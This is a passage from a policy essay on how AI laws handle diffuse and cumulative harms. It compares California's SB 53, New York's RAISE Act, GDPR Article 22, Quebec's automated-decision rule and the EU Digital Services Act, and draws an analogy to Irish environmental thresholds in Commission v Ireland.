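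It is also hard to say who would be responsible. The same work accepts that no single agent or defining event causes the harm, and concludes that much of the response would have to come downstream, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs. This is a good reason to keep gradual disempowerment out of SB 53, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Fining one developer for a national fall in wages would be unfair and achieve little.

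The argument is even harder to test, because nobody could observe a permanent loss of human control and report it afterward. But some predictions follow from its intermediate steps. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that depend less on taxes from workers should become less responsive to voters. Oil-rich states are a rough comparison. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway has stayed democratic. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection. For now, it is plausible that serious harm can build up without an incident, but the claim that it will end in catastrophe rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

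### The case for a narrow definition

With a narrow definition, developers know what to look for. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* contrasts the RAISE Act's specific target with the bias, discrimination and consumer deception that most state AI laws address. A company can work out whether the Act applies from its revenue and planned computation, without the kind of dispute under way in Colorado over the phrase "materially influence". Its safety staff can then use existing tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, instead of trying to measure every way a chatbot might leave society worse off.

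The duties are also enforceable without proof of harm. California's attorney general only has to show that a large developer failed to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident, or made a misleading statement. Compliance with a framework is harder to check than publication, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, which is unlikely to be much of a deterrent.

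The third advantage is the limited burden. California's legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules without freezing the technology. This justifies the compute and revenue tests better than the single-incident rule. If California restored "scheme, or course of conduct", the law would still cover the same few companies and impose the same kinds of duty. The only added duty would be to consider long campaigns by their models as well as sudden attacks.

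Covering the 1.1 million unrelated frauds would be a much larger change. Criminals do not need a frontier model to write a convincing email, so the laws would also have to cover developers below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or fraudsters could switch to those developers' models. Legislators would also need to say how much fraud a developer should prevent when the same model writes millions of honest emails.

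Starting in January 2027, California will review each year which models and developers its Act covers, but not which harms count as catastrophic. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

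## Rules that do not require a significant effect

The GDPR's general duties, such as processing personal data fairly, openly and on a lawful basis, apply even when the processing has no significant effect on anyone. Defenders of Article 22 can therefore reply that its gaps do little harm because other rules fill them.

A review by Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, published by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, concluded that the GDPR had protected people in many cases that did not meet the conditions of Article 22. For example, authorities and courts in France and Sweden found live facial recognition in schools unlawful without considering whether Article 22 applied. The review covered 19 court rulings and more than 50 decisions, opinions and guidance documents from regulators, up to April 2022. This material came from 18 countries in the European Economic Area, the UK, and the EU's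 own data protection supervisor.

A Norwegian case comes closest to involving a diffuse harm. After the pandemic stopped exams in 2020, the International Baccalaureate Office set students' grades partly from their schools' past results. Norway's data protection authority announced that it intended to order corrections because the grades reflected the school as well as the student, which made them unfair and inaccurate. The authority did not have to work out how much any student had lost, so its reasoning would cover someone marked down by a single point. The order remained a proposal because the authority then passed its findings to the UK regulator.

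General duties can also apply without helping the people affected. Dutch applicants for gun licences had to complete a digital questionnaire that assessed them psychologically. A court in The Hague held in 2020 that Article 22 did not apply, because the licensing decisions were not solely automated. The state still needed a lawful basis for the questionnaire, and the court found that it had one.

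The review covers only disputes that reached a court or regulator. It therefore cannot show how often general duties fail because nobody notices the harm, which is the main worry about diffuse harm.

### A bank that ranked its customers' anger

Budapest Bank recorded its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and employees used the ranking to choose whom to call back. The system kept the results for 45 days. These facts come from *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary by Hungary's data protection authority on the European Data Protection Board's website.

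In February 2022 the Hungarian authority fined the bank about €650,000 and told it to stop analysing emotions. A court later upheld the decision, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The authority found breaches of eleven GDPR provisions, but not of Article 22. The summary gives no reason for this, but a claim under Article 22 would have been weak because employees chose whom to call and the usual effect on a customer was a phone call.

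Several general duties did the work instead:

- **Transparency.** The bank had not told customers about the analysis.
- **Lawful basis.** The bank relied on its legitimate interests, which it had to weigh against those of its customers. Its assessment included no real measures to reduce the risk.
- **The right to object.** Customers had no technical means of opting out, and the bank knew this when it planned the system.
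- **Data protection by design.** The bank had to build safeguards into the system, and had not.

The bank had also carried out an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment confirmed that the risk was high, but the bank ran the system anyway, with documented safeguards that it never put into practice. The assessment helped the regulator prove its case but had not protected any customers before then.

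### What the general duties still need

These duties apply without a significant effect, but only where a controller processes personal data. If a chatbot misleads a million people about the tax on pension withdrawals, the company that runs it is probably a controller for any personal data they typed. But the GDPR's accuracy duty covers only personal data, not false statements about tax law, so the company could process every conversation lawfully while giving wrong answers.

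These duties address cumulative harm better than rules that require a significant effect. A ride-hailing firm that pays one driver two per cent less on every trip has to be fair and open about its pricing system as a whole, so the driver does not need to show that any one fare had a significant effect. The duties address upstream harm poorly, because a developer may not process any data about the people its model affects.

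Weighing legitimate interests can also go wrong when a harm is spread across many people. If a firm gains £1 from each of a million customers, and each customer loses £2, the firm can present its interest as £1 million and the customer's as £2. A fair comparison would set the firm's £1 million against the customers' combined £2 million. Regulators can insist on this comparison, but the firm does the first calculation itself and rarely has to show it to anyone.

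### Quebec's rule without a threshold

Quebec's rule on automated decisions does not require a significant effect. Since September 2023, section 12.1 of its privacy law for businesses, *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (Québec Official Publisher), has applied to any decision about a person "based exclusively on an automated processing" of personal information. A business must tell people that a decision was automated when it tells them the result, or earlier. If they ask, it must disclose the information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

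The law firm Torys (2022) notes that automated processes range from a yes-or-no check for one piece of information to algorithms that recommend content or search results. If courts count all of these as decisions, Quebec's rule covers the film recommendations that the ICO's draft guidance would usually leave out. The rule's other conditions still exclude many cases. For example, section 12.1, like Article 22, does not apply when a manager properly reads the file.

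In the earlier notation, Quebec has set *T* to zero. If each fare is a decision, the driver who makes 80 trips a week for 50 weeks would be entitled to 4,000 notices a year and could question every decision, even with only 30p at stake, though few drivers would. The right to the reasons behind the fares may be more useful. Businesses must keep the information behind a decision for at least a year, so a driver could ask for twelve months of it and look for a pattern, which the firm would not have to do itself.

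There is little evidence yet of the rule's burdens or benefits. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, says in its five-year report, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), that it is too early to measure all the effects of the reform that introduced section 12.1. It does criticise procedural duties in Quebec's privacy laws more generally, which in its view sometimes place a heavy burden on low-risk practices and let risky ones continue as long as the firm has followed the procedure.

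The regulator would require an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems meant to make automated decisions about people, and have the government list the situations that always or never need a privacy impact assessment. It does not propose adding a significance test to section 12.1. It also doubts that individual control, on which Quebec's laws largely rest, can deal with problems that affect a whole society. For the future, it suggests considering bans on some practices, collective management of data, and checks on technologies before they reach the public. Its experience therefore gives little support to the idea that a lower threshold would solve the problem of diffuse harm.

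### Forty-five million users

The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) depend on how many people use a service. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine because it had passed 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). They bring the number of designated services to 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026), and ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026).

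Under the DSA, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These risks include harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, which the DSA takes to include consumer protection. The duties apply even if no user can show a significant effect and nobody has made a decision. Misleading answers about pensions could therefore belong in OpenAI's assessment, even if each reader loses only a few pounds.

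Whether the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI to assess the risks of ChatGPT's wrong answers may depend on whether they came from a web search, even though a user who relies on a wrong tax rate loses as much either way. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million users who triggered the designation are users of ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled this.

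The type of service also matters. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

A threshold based on user numbers suits diffuse harm, because small losses add up to a large total only when many people bear them. If each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU lost 10 cents, the total would be about €15.9 million. But the DSA counts users separately for each service. If a developer's model reached 60 million people through 300 apps with 200,000 users each, none of the apps would come near the threshold of 45 million. The threshold also applies only to search engines and online platforms, which excludes most of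 those apps, as well as hiring tools and an agent that clears a landlord's inbox.

OpenAI will write its own risk assessment, much as developers do under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, but outsiders can check more of this one. For example, Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's access rights to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask for data on how often ChatGPT misstates tax rules. A regulator could then estimate *n* × *e*, which no single user could do.

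Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) is less optimistic about the present rules. In *Collective Societal Risks*, it argues that they mostly apply when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, while much of AI's influence is lawful, gradual and thinly spread. That seems too harsh on the DSA, which requires a service to assess its effects on elections or public health even if its content is legal. The board argues more convincingly that regulators will struggle to trace such effects to a particular company. It wants better access to data and stronger supervision under existing laws, and does not propose new ones.

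### Smuha's three kinds of harm

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the size of a threshold. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm sets back one person's interests. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm sets back an interest, such as fair elections or equal treatment, that is shared by everyone, including people who have never dealt with the system.

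The formula *n* × *e* measures collective harm, such as a million pension losses of £2 each, reasonably well. It captures little of the societal harm from a manipulated referendum, because the persuaded voters may have lost nothing themselves.

Smuha gives three reasons why individual rights do not protect these shared interests. People often do not know that a system has harmed them (the knowledge gap problem). If they do know, the harm may be too small to justify a complaint (the threshold problem). And they may have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, even though it harms others (the egocentrism problem). Quebec's notices help with the knowledge gap problem but do not address the egocentrism problem.

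Environmental law faced similar difficulties, because a factory's smoke may do no one neighbour enough harm to be worth a lawsuit. Smuha proposes borrowing three of its tools:

1. **Public oversight.** Developers and users of AI systems that could harm society would have to meet set standards and publish an impact assessment beforehand, and in some cases the public could comment on it.
2. **Public monitoring.** An independent body would gather information on AI's effects over time, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution.
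3. **Rights for everyone.** Any member of the public could request information about a public authority's AI systems, comment on its plans, and challenge decisions that broke the rules, without having suffered harm.

Under this scheme, before a welfare office could buy software to detect fraud, it would have to publish an assessment of the software's effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law. Even a resident who had never claimed a benefit could object. The GDPR also has impact assessments, but a firm can generally keep them private, as Budapest Bank did. Colorado repealed its assessment requirement before it took effect.

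### Irish bogs and the sum of small projects

Environmental law also has a tested rule for when to add up small effects. A 1985 EU directive required countries to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Governments could set thresholds for many kinds of project, and Ireland based its thresholds on size. The European Commission took Ireland to court, and the European Court of Justice decided the case in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), known as *Commission v Ireland*.

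| Type of project | Size at which Ireland required an assessment | What escaped, or could escape |
|---|---|---|
| New forest | 70 hectares, including adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years | Adjoining forests by different developers who each stayed below 70 |
| Land reclamation | 100 hectares | 59 sites in the Burren, a rare limestone landscape, totalling 256 hectares |
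| Peat extraction | 50 hectares | Every peat project in the country |
| Intensive farming on semi-natural land | 100 hectares | Sheep grazing on about 60,000 hectares |

The sites in the Burren averaged 4.3 hectares, less than a twentieth of the threshold, and together covered more than two and a half times the threshold. The judges held that Ireland could not rely on size alone. A small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place, and many small projects can do it together. If *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the effects of all the projects that a threshold leaves out, the Court in substance required

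*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ < *T*,

where *T* is a significant effect on the environment. It is fair to compare the sum with *T* here, because all the projects damage the same landscape.

Ireland's forest rule already counted what one applicant had planted over three years, much as courts in the cases on shadow bans and drivers' pay could count the total effect of one controller's measure. The Court considered Ireland's rule insufficient because several developers could together cover a whole bog with trees while each stayed within the limit. No court has yet added up the effects of several controllers' automated decisions in this way.

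Ireland also argued that separate rules on habitats already protected the most sensitive sites. The judges rejected this because nothing in the directive excluded places that other laws protected in other ways. Their ruling shows a court refusing to assume that overlapping laws add up to full protection, but it concerned only one directive, so it does not defeat the argument that general duties fill the gaps in Article 22.

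Ireland also argued that the Commission had not proved any actual abuse of the thresholds. The Court replied that the wording of the Irish rules was enough, since the directive aimed to prevent damage. A similar approach to AI would let a regulator object to a threshold because of what it allows, without first proving actual harm, such as a loss of £2 to each of a million people.

The Commission's claim about sheep grazing failed for a different reason. The Court accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might harm the environment, but the Commission had not shown that grazing was a "project". It is similarly hard to show that the chatbot's pension advice is a "decision".

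The EU amended the directive in 1997 to require countries to consider how projects combine. Ireland now also examines projects case by case. Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025) reviews this system.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The comparison works well for harms that build up slowly, come from many sources, and give no single victim a strong reason to sue. It works less well for measurement, because shifts in opinion are harder to add up than hectares of lost limestone. Smuha accepts that harm to the rule of law, for example, is hard to measure, and suggests breaking it into parts, as existing international indices do. That would give regulators numbers to track, but a country's score could fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

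The **baseline** is also a problem. Old maps and photographs show what the Burren looked like before the bulldozers came, but there is no similar record of what people would have believed without chatbots. Even with these records, the two sides in Ireland disagreed about what to compare the damage with. The government pointed out that the reclaimed land was under 1 per cent of the Burren. A ride-hailing firm might similarly say that its driver still earns 98 per cent of the usual fare.

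**Finding the source** of a harm can be harder or easier with AI than with pollution. Smuha describes a problem of "many hands" at three levels: the components in a system, the people in an organisation, and the network of organisations that use the system. But many of those involved may be using the same few models. If ten hiring products share a flaw because they share a model, one developer can correct it for all of them, which nobody could have done for the 59 sites in the Burren.

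Environmental regulators can add up the effects of separate projects before a new one starts, because developers usually need permission and the planning authority can check a map for other projects nearby. Most AI products need no permission, and there is no obvious equivalent of the map. A regulator would first have to choose where to add up the effects, such as across all graduate jobs in one city, and then find out which software the employers use.

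It would also have to specify who pays for the assessment. If Ireland had applied its 100-hectare limit to the running total in the Burren, 23 sites of average size could have gone ahead without an assessment, and the 24th would have needed one. The 24th farmer could fairly object to paying for a study of damage that neighbours had mostly caused. With a shared AI model, it would make more sense to charge the developer than the latest employer to buy the product.

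### What wider triggers cost

The strongest practical objection to a wider trigger is that it burdens harmless uses. Ireland told the Court that assessing a small plot of bog would cost so much relative to the likely return that families could no longer cut turf for their own fires. Irish farmers would have needed prior consent to graze a few more sheep. A shop that had to assess every small piece of software might likewise stop using it.

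The choice of trigger can greatly affect the cost of finding harmful uses of AI. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 uses are harmful, and an assessment costs £5,000 and always detects the harm. Assessing every use costs £50 million, or £500,000 for each harmful use found. If a quick screening picks out 1,000 uses that include 80 of the harmful ones, assessing only those 1,000 costs £5 million, or £62,500 for each harmful use found. The screening saves £45 million but misses 20 harmful uses, so it is worthwhile unless the missed uses cause, on average, more than £2.25 million of preventable harm each.

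The misleading pension answers, at £2 million in total, come close to that limit, and a slightly more popular chatbot would exceed it. A screening that considers only the effect on each person would miss both. This is a reason to include the number of users in the screening, as well as the sensitivity of the use.

Broad duties can also be too vague to follow. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna call fairness one of the least explored principles in data protection law, although regulators have begun to use it more. They think it could extend to imbalances of power. This breadth lets regulators deal with new harms, but a firm cannot easily check in advance whether its pricing software is fair in this sense. An assessment duty is easier to comply with, because the firm only has to study the effects and take reasonable steps, but it is also easier to satisfy with paperwork.

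Enforcement is the weakest point of these rules. Quebec's regulator oversees both privacy and access to official documents with 92 authorised posts and a budget of C$12.2 million for 2026–27, and it considers these resources insufficient. Hungary's regulator learned of Budapest Bank's software only by chance, during a separate procedure, although the bank's own assessment had described the risk as high.

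Publishing assessments would make discovery less dependent on luck. Quebec's regulator recommends that public bodies publish summaries of some of their assessments. It also recommends that all organisations keep an internal register, with penalties for skipping a legally required assessment. Under these proposals, a bank's customers still would not see what the bank had written about them.
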